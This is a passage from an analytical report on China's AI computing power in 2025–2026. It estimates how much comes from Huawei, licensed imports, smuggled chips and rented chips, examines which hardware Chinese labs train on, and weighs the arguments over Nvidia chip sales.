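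The TSMC dies mainly complicate how to interpret the existing stock. Chips made with them work as well as any other Ascends, but Huawei cannot expect to get another 2.9 million dies the same way. Its newer 950 series uses dies from SMIC. Epoch AI estimated in September that the 950s provide about 540,000 of the 880,000 H100e that Huawei is producing in 2026, so at least 60% of that output has Chinese-made logic.

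The rest comes from 430,000 more 910Cs, which need 860,000 dies. Together with the earlier Ascends, they would bring the total number of dies needed to about 2.8 million, or 3.9 million if 30% of packages failed. The TSMC supply could just cover 2.8 million, but not 3.9 million. Unless very few of Huawei's packages fail, SMIC must already have made a substantial part of the 910 series.

### Comparing the total with other estimates

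Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, compared with about 25% for Google alone. The Chinese figure covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei but leaves out smuggled and rented ones. The same categories in ChinaTalk's estimate add up to about 1.16 million H100e, or just under 6% of a world total of 20 million. ChinaTalk took most of those numbers from Epoch AI, so a close match is expected. Adding smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers raises China's share to about 14%.

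Nvidia chips still provide more computing power inside China than Huawei's when smuggled chips are included, with about 890,000 H100 equivalents against Huawei's 701,000, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch AI, which leaves smuggled chips out of its count, found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source during 2025.

A Chinese official figure offers a more independent check. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article quotes a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second. The quotation does not give the length of the numbers used in those operations, so there are two plausible conversions:

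- at 16 bits, where an H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops: 1.6 million H100e
- at 8 bits, where it performs 1.979 petaflops: 800,000 H100e

Chinese agencies usually quote AI capacity at 16 bits. If they did so here, the official total is 12% below ChinaTalk's 1.82 million for chips inside China. Officials may not have counted smuggled chips, and without those ChinaTalk's figure would be 1.36 million, so the official total lies between ChinaTalk's two figures. It supports ChinaTalk's estimate of the size of the stock reasonably well, but it doesn't show how much of the stock is Chinese.

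Data-centre capacity is less helpful for checking the chip count. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's fleet at more than 24 gigawatts and reports that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. At the power draw of an H200 server, 1.8 million H100e would need about 2.3 gigawatts. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, but AI would still account for a small part of the fleet, so a large error in the chip count would be hard to detect from total capacity.

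### Problems with the demand estimate

ChinaTalk reached its demand-based estimate of 2.8 million H100e in four steps:

- chips needed to answer users' requests at any moment: 237,000 H100e
- chips needed if 55% of them are busy: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000
- with 128,000 more for training: about 558,000
- the whole stock, if 20% of it is in use: 558,000 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million

The last step seems to allow for idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. ChinaTalk puts training at 298 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to 34,000 chips running constantly. Adding the 237,000 used for inference gives 271,000 busy chips, and dividing that by 20% gives a stock of about 1.4 million H100e.

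That is half the published figure, and less than ChinaTalk counted inside China alone. It does not prove that the chip count is too high, because using 10% instead of 20% would bring the total back to 2.7 million. The demand estimate also cannot confirm the domestic share, because there is no way to tell from a user's question which company's chip processed it.

### Smuggled and rented chips together

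In November 2026, Grunewald wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips "probably make up almost half" of China's AI computing power. In ChinaTalk's figures they make up 52%. Huawei's growth during 2026 could explain the small difference.

Estimates that give domestic chips a much higher share usually measure something other than total compute. For example, WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from a data vendor, reports that 41% of the AI-server chips shipped in China in 2025 were Chinese-made. This figure is based on the number of chips, so an H20 counts as much as a B200, which does about 17 times as much arithmetic. It also excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

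### The 2026 import forecast

After Washington agreed to H200 sales, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire a median of 320,000 B300-equivalents of computing power in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Most of this was expected to come from licensed H200s, with a median of 230,000 B300-equivalents. One B300 is worth about 3.8 H200s, so this is about 874,000 H200s, almost the whole estimated cap.

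What arrived was much less:

40,000 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 10,500 B300-equivalents

This is under 5% of the forecast. Even if all of the roughly 89,000 chips implied by Nvidia's revenue had gone to the mainland, the total would be about 23,000, or a tenth of the forecast.

Washington approved about as many chips as the forecast assumed, but Beijing kept most of them out. By June, Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) had concluded that American companies would no longer dominate the Chinese market.

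The forecast also gave each source's expected share: about 60% from licensed H200s, about 25% from Huawei, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally outside China. These percentages do not follow from the medians, since dividing 230,000 by 320,000 gives 72% rather than 60%.

That need not be a mistake. A forecast of this kind covers many possible futures, and the average share across them can differ from one median divided by another. Suppose there were three equally likely futures, with 90,000 B300-equivalents from other sources in each:

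| Licensed imports | Total | Licensed share |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 140,000 | 36% |
| 230,000 | 320,000 | 72% |
| 300,000 | 390,000 | 77% |

The medians are 230,000 and 320,000, as in the forecast, but the average share is 62%. The scenario in which Beijing blocks most imports lowers the average without changing either median. The three scenarios are hypothetical, but the actual year was more extreme than the worst of them.

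Huawei did better than expected. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100e for 2026 is about 232,000 B300-equivalents, almost exactly the amount forecast for H200 imports. Much of the difference between Huawei's expected and estimated output comes from the Ascend 950PR, which avoided the HBM shortage.

### Where the stock stands at the end of 2026

A rough estimate of this year's additions can bring the April account up to date:

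| Source | Added in 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 |
| Licensed imports | 40,000 |
| Unlicensed imports | 400,000 |
| Remote access | 200,000 to 970,000 |

The smuggling figure assumes that smuggling in 2026 was similar to 2025, and is about midway between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates for 2025. It could easily be too low, since Nanos and colleagues believe that 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips have ended up in China. The low figure for remote access assumes that ByteDance took 70% of the capacity that DayOne's Nusajaya campus added between January and October, and that no other Chinese company rented additional capacity. The high figure assumes that Chinese companies use a third of the AI chips that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand imported this year.

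On these assumptions, Huawei supplied about two-thirds of the computing power added inside China in 2026, and between 38% and 58% of all additions when rented chips are included. Counting other Chinese designers' chips would raise those shares a little. The 880,000 figure is Huawei's production, not what customers have installed, so some of those chips will not be running until 2027.

Adding a year's growth to the April stock gives 4.4 to 5.1 million H100e. The domestic share rises from 32% to 35–41%, and smuggled and rented chips make up 48–56% of the total. The 48% figure is consistent with Grunewald's "almost half".

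An Institute for Progress study in October put China's accessible computing power at a similar total, 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. The study projected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it from American-designed chips. It projected that remote access would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e, accounting for more than 40% of the total increase.

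The November rule, which came out a few weeks later, most threatens the forecast for rented compute. Without the 2.8 million rented H100e, China would have 6 million H100e in 2027, and its own designs would make up 51% of the total instead of 35%.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* models a broader crackdown, in which the United States enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws H200 licences. American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies could use, instead of 6 times. If the American total stayed the same, that would halve the computing power available to Chinese companies. By 2030 the gap would depend mainly on Chinese chip factories, and Rhodium Group estimates it at 17 times if they expand slowly and 5 times if they do well.

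## Which chips Chinese developers use to train and run their leading models

Chinese developers still appear to train their best models on Nvidia chips. Huawei's Ascends and other Chinese chips run many of those models for users, and several companies have used these chips to train smaller or less prominent models. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next flagship model, V5, on Ascends in 2027.

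National totals don't show which chips Chinese developers use for their leading models. Chinese-made chips provide a third of the country's computing power, but they could be doing none of the frontier training or a lot of it. The evidence has to come from individual developers, and its quality varies. Some have named their chips in technical papers, but a company using chips that the US government has never licensed for China has good reason not to disclose them.

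| Developer | Model | Reported training hardware | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | Nvidia H800 | Company paper |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Nvidia Blackwell | Traces in the published weights |
| DeepSeek | V5, planned | Huawei Ascend 950 | Unnamed industry sources |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Nvidia Blackwell | Traces in the weights, a US official |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia | Unnamed sources |
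| ByteDance | Doubao | Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia | Unnamed sources |
| Zhipu | GLM-Image | Huawei Ascend | Company statement |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei Ascend | Company paper |

### DeepSeek's return to Nvidia

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips for the successor to its R1 reasoning model. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. The sources blamed unstable operation, slow links between chips and weaker software. The press called the delayed model R2, but DeepSeek's next flagship was V4, released in spring 2026.

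*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's paper on that model, fits this account. It describes V4's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip. DeepSeek tested one important method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips but published only the version for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools. It also designed its software so that engineers could check the results, bit for bit, against hand-written CUDA programs. Nvidia was evidently the reference platform, although a company could develop its software this way and still do some of the training elsewhere.

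Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that, within hours of V4's release, Huawei announced that its new Ascend 950PR and 950DT could run inference on the model. The market research firm TrendForce adds that older Ascends and Cambricon's chips could run it too. It calls this the first time that Chinese chips had collectively supported a model from its first day. That may overstate how new this was, because Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes the same kind of support for DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp a few months earlier. In early 2025, getting R1 running on Huawei's cloud had taken a couple of weeks.

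DeepSeek took longer to release tools for developers, adding Ascend support to six of its software packages on 30 September 2026, about five months after V4 came out. These include the packages it uses for matrix multiplication and for moving data between chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware that DeepSeek cannot otherwise buy in sufficient quantity, and DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineers to make them run. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

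DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In November a Chinese financial newspaper, STAR Market Daily, cited unnamed people in the industry as saying that DeepSeek would train V5 on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, specifies the 950 as the core training hardware. One DeepSeek plan to train on Ascends has already failed, so the V5 plan remains an intention until the model exists.

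### Traces of Blackwell in the published weights

A model's published weights contain some evidence of the hardware used to make it. A model begins as a set of random numbers, which depend partly on the type of chip that generated them. Training gradually adjusts these numbers, but faint traces of the starting values survive.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* used these traces to investigate models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, the start-up MiniMax and the payments company Ant Group. The group searched for the combination of chip and software settings that would reproduce each model's starting values. Six models released since April matched Blackwell, while earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper, the previous generation. The group confirmed the match for Kimi K3 and V4-Flash, the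 smaller version of V4, by running the test on real Blackwell chips.

The Hopper result for DeepSeek supports the method, because DeepSeek had said it used H800s, which are Hopper chips. However, a model's starting values don't prove which chips trained it. Generating these random numbers is a tiny part of the work, and a developer could in principle do it on one Blackwell server and then train on thousands of other chips. But there is little reason to do so, and engineers normally start a model on the cluster that will train it. Unemployment Labs therefore describes its finding as support for Blackwell training, not proof.

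The traces also cannot show where the chips were, since they would look the same either way. DeepSeek and the others must have used Blackwells abroad, which was generally legal before November, or smuggled ones in China.

### Moonshot's chips in China, Thailand and Europe

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Stanciuc. Within days, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using banned chips. He wrote that the company had obtained servers containing GB300s and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

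Kratsios said that acquiring the servers and renting similar ones in Thailand both broke the rules. Moonshot would have needed an American licence to acquire the servers, wherever it put them, but it could generally rent similar ones in Thailand legally. Kratsios posted his accusation without coordinating with the Commerce Department, which enforces those rules, and the department's enforcement staff then began reviewing remote access as a still-legal practice. Later evidence from K3's weights supports his claim about the type of chip, but not his claim that Moonshot broke the law.

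Moonshot may also be using Nvidia chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to financing documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers in Qingyang, a computing hub in the west of the country, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The owner was Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show where that company got them. Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro both said they did no business with the firms involved.

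Moonshot says the documents are wrong. It denies any business relationship with Lingmeixin and says it neither took part in the financing nor approved it. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment, which could mean that someone corrected an error or hid a genuine deal. A Beijing bank had accepted the rental contract as security for a 200 million yuan loan, so it presumably thought the contract was real. But Lingmeixin had an obvious reason to claim a famous tenant when it sought the loan.

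Even if the documents are right, they do not explain K3. Moonshot signed the deal the month after K3's release, and the cluster is small. At the usual eight chips per server:

- 32 × 8 = 256 B300s
- 256 × 3.4 ≈ 870 H100e

That is enough to adapt a model or serve some of its users, but far too little to train a large frontier model in a reasonable time. Bloomberg estimates that the rent, about $2 million per server, was roughly 350% above the American rate. A developer would probably not pay that much if a Chinese chip or a foreign cluster could easily do the same job.

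Moonshot has been looking for more capacity. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot's next model would be much larger than K3 and that the company wanted more Blackwells for it. In early November, CNBC reported that Moonshot was talking to at least one European data centre about clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips. Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference but also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

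### Alibaba and ByteDance

There is more evidence about where Alibaba and ByteDance train their models than about which chips they used to train a particular one. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that both companies were training their latest language models, including Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, in Southeast Asian data centres. Both companies' known rentals of computing clusters in the region are consistent with this report, but no public document links any of those clusters to a named version of Qwen or Doubao.

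Unemployment Labs' evidence covers neither company, so the case for Qwen and Doubao is weaker than the one for V4 and K3.

Inside China, Alibaba also has chips from its own design unit, T-Head. Hugging Face describes the newer ones as built for inference. T-Head has sold only about 70,500 H100e in total, and training a frontier model on T-Head chips alone would take a large share of those.

ByteDance has the widest known mix of sources. Besides its rented Blackwells, it has about 10,000 licensed H200s in mainland China and has reportedly ordered Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards. The H200s are the most useful of its confirmed chips in China for training. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, 10,000 of them could repeat that training run in about 12 days:

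2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 10,000 ≈ 279 hours

ByteDance uses its chips for language models, but also to recommend videos on TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin, and to provide cloud services. Not all the computing power it rents in Johor is therefore available for training Doubao.

### Models trained on Chinese chips

The United States blacklisted Zhipu, a Beijing developer, in January 2025, which gives it a particularly strong reason to avoid Nvidia. In January 2026 Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips, from data preparation to the finished model. Zhipu described it as among the best open models of its kind. But image generators are much smaller than leading language models, and GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, one per cent as many as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

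For the company's best-known models, the GLM language models, the evidence points the other way. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on using Ascends to train DeepSeek's V4, lists Zhipu's GLM-5 with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models as examples of work tied to Nvidia-style or Google-style hardware. This is only a passing remark in a review of earlier research, but it comes from engineers who specialise in Ascends and would have been glad to cite an example that used Chinese chips.

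Huawei has trained a much larger language model itself. *Pangu Ultra MoE*, its 2025 paper, describes training a model with 718 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek's V3, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. This shows that a long training run at that scale is possible on Huawei's chips, at least for engineers with direct access to the chips' designers. But Pangu has had little influence compared with DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi, and Shan and Patel do not consider Huawei to have a frontier lab.

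Other developers have used Chinese chips for part of their training. Hugging Face reports that Baidu used more than 5,000 of its Kunlun P800 chips to train Qianfan-VL, which handles images and text. This was continued training, in which a developer trains an existing model on more data. Ant Group trained its Ling model on clusters that mixed Nvidia chips with Ascend and Cambricon ones. Ant still seems to need Nvidia chips, since it is also one of the four companies whose newest models carry traces of Blackwell.

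In its own experiment, the Shenzhen institute further trained DeepSeek's finished V4 models to solve scheduling and logistics problems. The largest version's average score rose from about 70% to 77%. The institute adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters on Ascend 910Cs, which is technically demanding, but specialising a finished model takes a small fraction of the computing DeepSeek needed to create it.

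### Why training is harder to move to Ascends

Memory is part of the reason. To run a model, a chip needs the parameters and some space for each user's conversation. To train it, the system must also store corrections to the parameters and running averages of past corrections. A common recipe needs about 16 bytes per parameter in all. For a model the size of V4-Pro, spread over 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each:

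- running it at 1 byte per parameter: 1.6 terabytes, or 13 chips
- training it at 16 bytes per parameter: 25.6 terabytes, or 200 chips

These figures leave out the intermediate results of the calculation, which need still more space. In practice, a developer uses thousands of chips to finish in weeks instead of years.

Those chips must keep exchanging data. Before tuning their system, the Shenzhen engineers found that communication took 52% of the time their Ascends spent running programs. Combining partial results from chips that shared a layer or worked on different batches of data took almost half of that communication time, and passing data between groups of chips that held successive parts of the model took another 37%.

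Sending text to the right "experts", the specialised parts of a model like V4, took only 15%, thanks to the fast links inside Huawei's CloudMatrix system. *DeepSeek-V4* shows why this step need not be a bottleneck, calculating that each gigabyte per second of connection speed supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second. An Ascend 950DT, at 1,000 trillion operations per second, would need about 163 gigabytes per second, while an H100 would need twice as much. Slower chips each need less connection speed, although a developer has to connect more of them.

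The other large slowdown came from software. DeepSeek's V4 uses sparse attention, which reduces computation by using only selected parts of the earlier text. On the Ascends, the kernels for sparse attention took about a quarter of the remaining calculation time, more than the model's main matrix multiplications. They spent most of that time fetching scattered pieces of data while the arithmetic units sat idle. Training also needs a backward version of each kernel, which inference doesn't use, to calculate corrections to the model's weights. The backward kernel for sparse attention was one of the slowest.

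The institute raised the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that went into useful calculation from 11.67% to 34.22% by rearranging the work and rewriting kernels, partly with an AI agent. A job that would have taken 100 days with the original open-source recipe would then take 34. So moving training to Ascends is delayed partly by the need to write software, and engineers can shorten that delay. But a developer that changes its model's design may have to redo much of this work.

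Inference software has similar gaps. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascends, examines the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. This version replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features, depending on the release. The consequences are milder than in training because an operator can work around a missing feature or serve a different model, whereas a developer may discover a subtle numerical error in training software only after weeks of work.

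Reliability matters more in training for the same reason. If a server fails during inference, other copies of the model take over its users. In a training run, one failure can stop every chip until the system restarts from its last saved state. Suppose each chip fails on average once in five years and each failure costs half an hour:

| Chips in the run | Time between failures | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
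| 10,000 | 4.4 hours | 11% |
| 20,000 | 2.2 hours | 23% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. A developer needs about two 950DTs to match one H200 in training, so it would have about twice as many failures even if Huawei's chips were as reliable as Nvidia's. Shan and Patel add that Huawei sells many variants of the 950 because few of its processors and memory stacks meet the full specification. A training run tends to run only as fast as its slowest chips, so mixing variants wastes some of the better chips' capacity.

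### Is it Nvidia for training and Chinese chips for inference?

This division describes DeepSeek well up to V4. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, likewise wrote that Chinese chipmakers in general had succeeded in inference but were struggling with training. Beijing's rationing of H200s follows the same division.

It is much less accurate for inference across the country. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which the Institute for Progress (IFP) considers about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Moonshot wanted European Blackwells mainly for inference. Chinese developers serve users with domestic chips where they can, but they also use Nvidia's.

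Training is also becoming harder to separate from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Generating the answers is inference, which is why IFP argued that inference had become central to training. DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Ascend chips covered the method it uses to generate these answers faster. A developer could therefore use Ascend chips to generate the answers and Nvidia chips to adjust the model, which would bring domestic chips into frontier training well before they could handle a whole run.

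### Training after the November rule

SemiAnalysis expects the American rule on remote access to push training into China and leave inference abroad. Alibaba, ByteDance and others could still train in China on their H200s and any smuggled Blackwells they can find before turning to Chinese chips.

DeepSeek's plan for V5 gives an idea of how many Ascends the alternative would take. Suppose V5 needs 20 times as much computing as V3 and DeepSeek uses 950DTs, each with half the arithmetic speed of an H800, equally efficiently:

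- 2.788 million × 20 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 112 million chip-hours
- on 100,000 chips: about 1,115 hours, or 46 days

That is a reasonable length for a training run, though the run would take about four and a half months if DeepSeek used the chips only a third as efficiently. The 100,000 chips would be nearly a third of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could probably supply one developer on this scale in 2027, but supplying several at once would be much harder.

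Licensing also complicates the other half of SemiAnalysis's forecast. The 8,000-chip clusters that Moonshot discussed in Europe were mainly for inference, but if they used B200s, each would be about 27 times the licence threshold. Moonshot would then need a licensed operator or would have to spread the work over dozens of small sites. Foreign inference may therefore be no easier to arrange than foreign training, even though it is easier to divide among sites.

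Developers' first reported responses suggest that they are losing foreign capacity for both training and inference. In the week of the rule's release, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre, according to two people cited in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the price Tencent agreed in Japan, that sum would have paid for about 1,900 B200s, roughly six times the threshold. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are reportedly shifting their Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. They can use Chinese chips for inference almost immediately, but moving their training will take longer because they must first adapt software that DeepSeek has spent more than a year getting to work on Ascends.

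## Whether access to Nvidia chips slows or helps China's own chip industry

Nvidia argues that cutting China off from its chips gives Huawei customers, revenue and experience. Opponents of the sales reply that Huawei already has more customers than it can serve. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the opponents on this point. Chinese companies seem to have sold nearly all the good AI chips they could make, so most Nvidia chips added to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Nvidia's argument is stronger on software, because developers who could get its chips had less reason to learn to train models on Chinese ones.

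### When a foreign chip displaces a Chinese one

An imported or rented chip displaces a Chinese one only if the customer would otherwise have bought the Chinese chip and its maker could have delivered it. That depends on unmet demand, the computing power that customers would pay for but cannot get:

displaced Chinese chips = foreign chips − unmet demand

A negative result means no displacement. Suppose Chinese factories can make 100 units of computing power a year, and 60 units of Nvidia chips arrive, which every customer prefers:

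| Customers want | Chinese sales without Nvidia | Chinese sales with Nvidia | Total with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 100 | 160 |
| 130 | 100 | 70 | 130 |
| 80 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

If customers want 250 units, keeping Nvidia out leaves China with 60 fewer, and its factories gain nothing except perhaps higher prices. If customers want only 80, keeping Nvidia out quadruples sales of Chinese chips, from 20 units to 80, without reducing China's computing power.

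The example treats all chips as alike and the 100 units as fixed. In practice, training chips can be scarce while weaker chips sit idle. Factory capacity also depends partly on earlier orders, because a company that expects to lose its customers will not build another production line.

Access to Nvidia chips can also deprive Huawei of experience without reducing its sales. For example, if DeepSeek gets the Nvidia chips and a provincial data centre gets the Ascends, Huawei earns the same revenue but learns less about training frontier models.

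### The case for selling

Jensen Huang repeated the argument for sales when two House committees questioned him on 1 December 2026. He wrote in his prepared remarks that banning all chip sales would push China to expand its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press report. In 2025 he had told investors that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition would make them stronger abroad as well.

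According to this argument, Nvidia sales slow China's own chip industry by keeping Chinese developers on CUDA and taking revenue that Huawei could have spent on better chips. Members of the Trump administration have made the same case. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

Huang accepts some limits on sales. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also acknowledged the need for strong licensing rules, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The two chairmen were not reassured and called on Congress to pass export-control legislation before the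 end of the year.

Huang's main evidence is that Nvidia has lost market share. He says its share was about 95% before the controls, a figure that Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* describes as hard to verify. The market research firm IDC put it at 55% in 2025. But a smaller share does not show that Huawei sold more chips because Nvidia sold fewer. If customers wanted every chip both companies could deliver, Huawei could have grown just as fast even if Nvidia had sold more.

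The strategy also works only if Beijing accepts the dependence it is meant to create. Lutnick gave Chinese officials a reason to refuse Nvidia's chips by describing dependence as the goal. After his remark, Chinese companies received instructions to stop ordering the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

### The case against

Opponents first argue that Huawei cannot make enough chips to fill the gap left by Nvidia in China, let alone compete with it abroad. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire estimated that Huawei would make about one million AI chips in 2026, or two million on very generous assumptions. Even two million would have only 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

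This forecast has held up well. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips falls between McGuire's two figures and also puts Huawei's computing power at slightly less than 4% of Nvidia's.

The second argument is about demand. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025) argues that selling the B30A, a half-size version of the B300, would not slow Huawei by taking its customers, because Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips anyway, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. The United States would also lose much of its lead. IFP calculated that American companies would acquire 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese ones in 2026 if Washington banned exports and stopped smuggling, but less than four times as much if it allowed the B30A.

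The two arguments cover different situations. While Chinese factories are short of parts, Nvidia's chips cannot displace many of the chips they make. If the factories later produce more than customers want, Beijing can reserve part of the market for them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, similarly argues that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, and that Nvidia's chips would help Chinese developers during the many years this takes. Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in the question, since Nvidia would earn money from the sales and Anthropic competes with the developers that would use the chips.

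But the demand argument also weakens the opponents' warnings. If Beijing keeps American chips out, permission to sell them adds little to China's computing power. In McGuire's scenario, three million H200s would go to China in 2026, but only about 40,000 had reached the mainland by November.

### What IDC's card counts show

IDC counts the AI accelerator cards, the boards or modules that hold the chips, that suppliers ship in China. Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million of about 4 million cards in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), a Reuters report. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's figures for the following six months:

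| Supplier | Cards in 2025 | Share | Cards, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 133,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |

The Chinese share, including smaller companies, was about half or slightly more by mid-2026. In July, Li (2026) reported a similar figure in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

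The counts also allow a rough test of displacement. Nvidia's shipments in the first half of 2026 were 44% lower than a year earlier, and Huawei had shipped between 300,000 and 400,000 cards in that earlier period. Subtracting from the 2025 totals gives the figures for each half-year:

| Half-year | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.21 million | 300,000 to 400,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 990,000 | 410,000 to 510,000 |
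| First half of 2026 | 678,000 | 572,000 |

Between the last two periods, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 310,000 cards and Huawei's rose by only 60,000 to 160,000. If Huawei had had a large stock of unsold chips, it should have picked up more of the lost sales. Its growth therefore seems to have been limited by how many chips it could make, although other Chinese suppliers also gained and IDC may have revised its figures between reports.

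### Why a card count is a poor measure of computing power

A count of 1.65 million cards sounds larger than the computing power behind it. In ChinaTalk's estimate of the total stock, the average Huawei chip is worth 0.56 H100e and the average chip from another Chinese designer 0.17. Applied to IDC's figures, these averages give:

- Huawei: 812,000 × 0.56 ≈ 455,000 H100e
- other Chinese makers: 838,000 × 0.17 ≈ 142,000 H100e
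- total: about 600,000 H100e

Nvidia would produce that much computing power in less than ten days at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026. Even 600,000 may be too high. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, though its specifications suggest about 80%. Memory varies even more between cards. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E is supposed to be comparable to Nvidia's H20, but Tom's Hardware puts its memory bandwidth at about 700 gigabytes per second, less than a fifth of the H20's.

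It is harder to say what share of the computing power was Chinese, because nobody outside IDC knows which Nvidia cards it counted. IDC did not say what made up Nvidia's share or whether it included the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two extreme assumptions, leaving out AMD, give very different results for 2025:

| Nvidia's 2.2 million cards | Nvidia's computing power (H100e) | Chinese share of the total |
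|---|---|---|
| All as fast as H20s | 330,000 | 64% |
| One in ten a B200, the rest like H20s | 847,000 | 41% |

IDC's count certainly includes more than licensed data-centre chips. It puts Nvidia cards at 2.2 million for 2025 alone, more than the 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese customers ever bought. The 678,000 cards counted in the first half of 2026 cannot be H200s, because almost none had arrived by then. They are probably mostly weaker cards that need no American licence, plus some smuggled chips.

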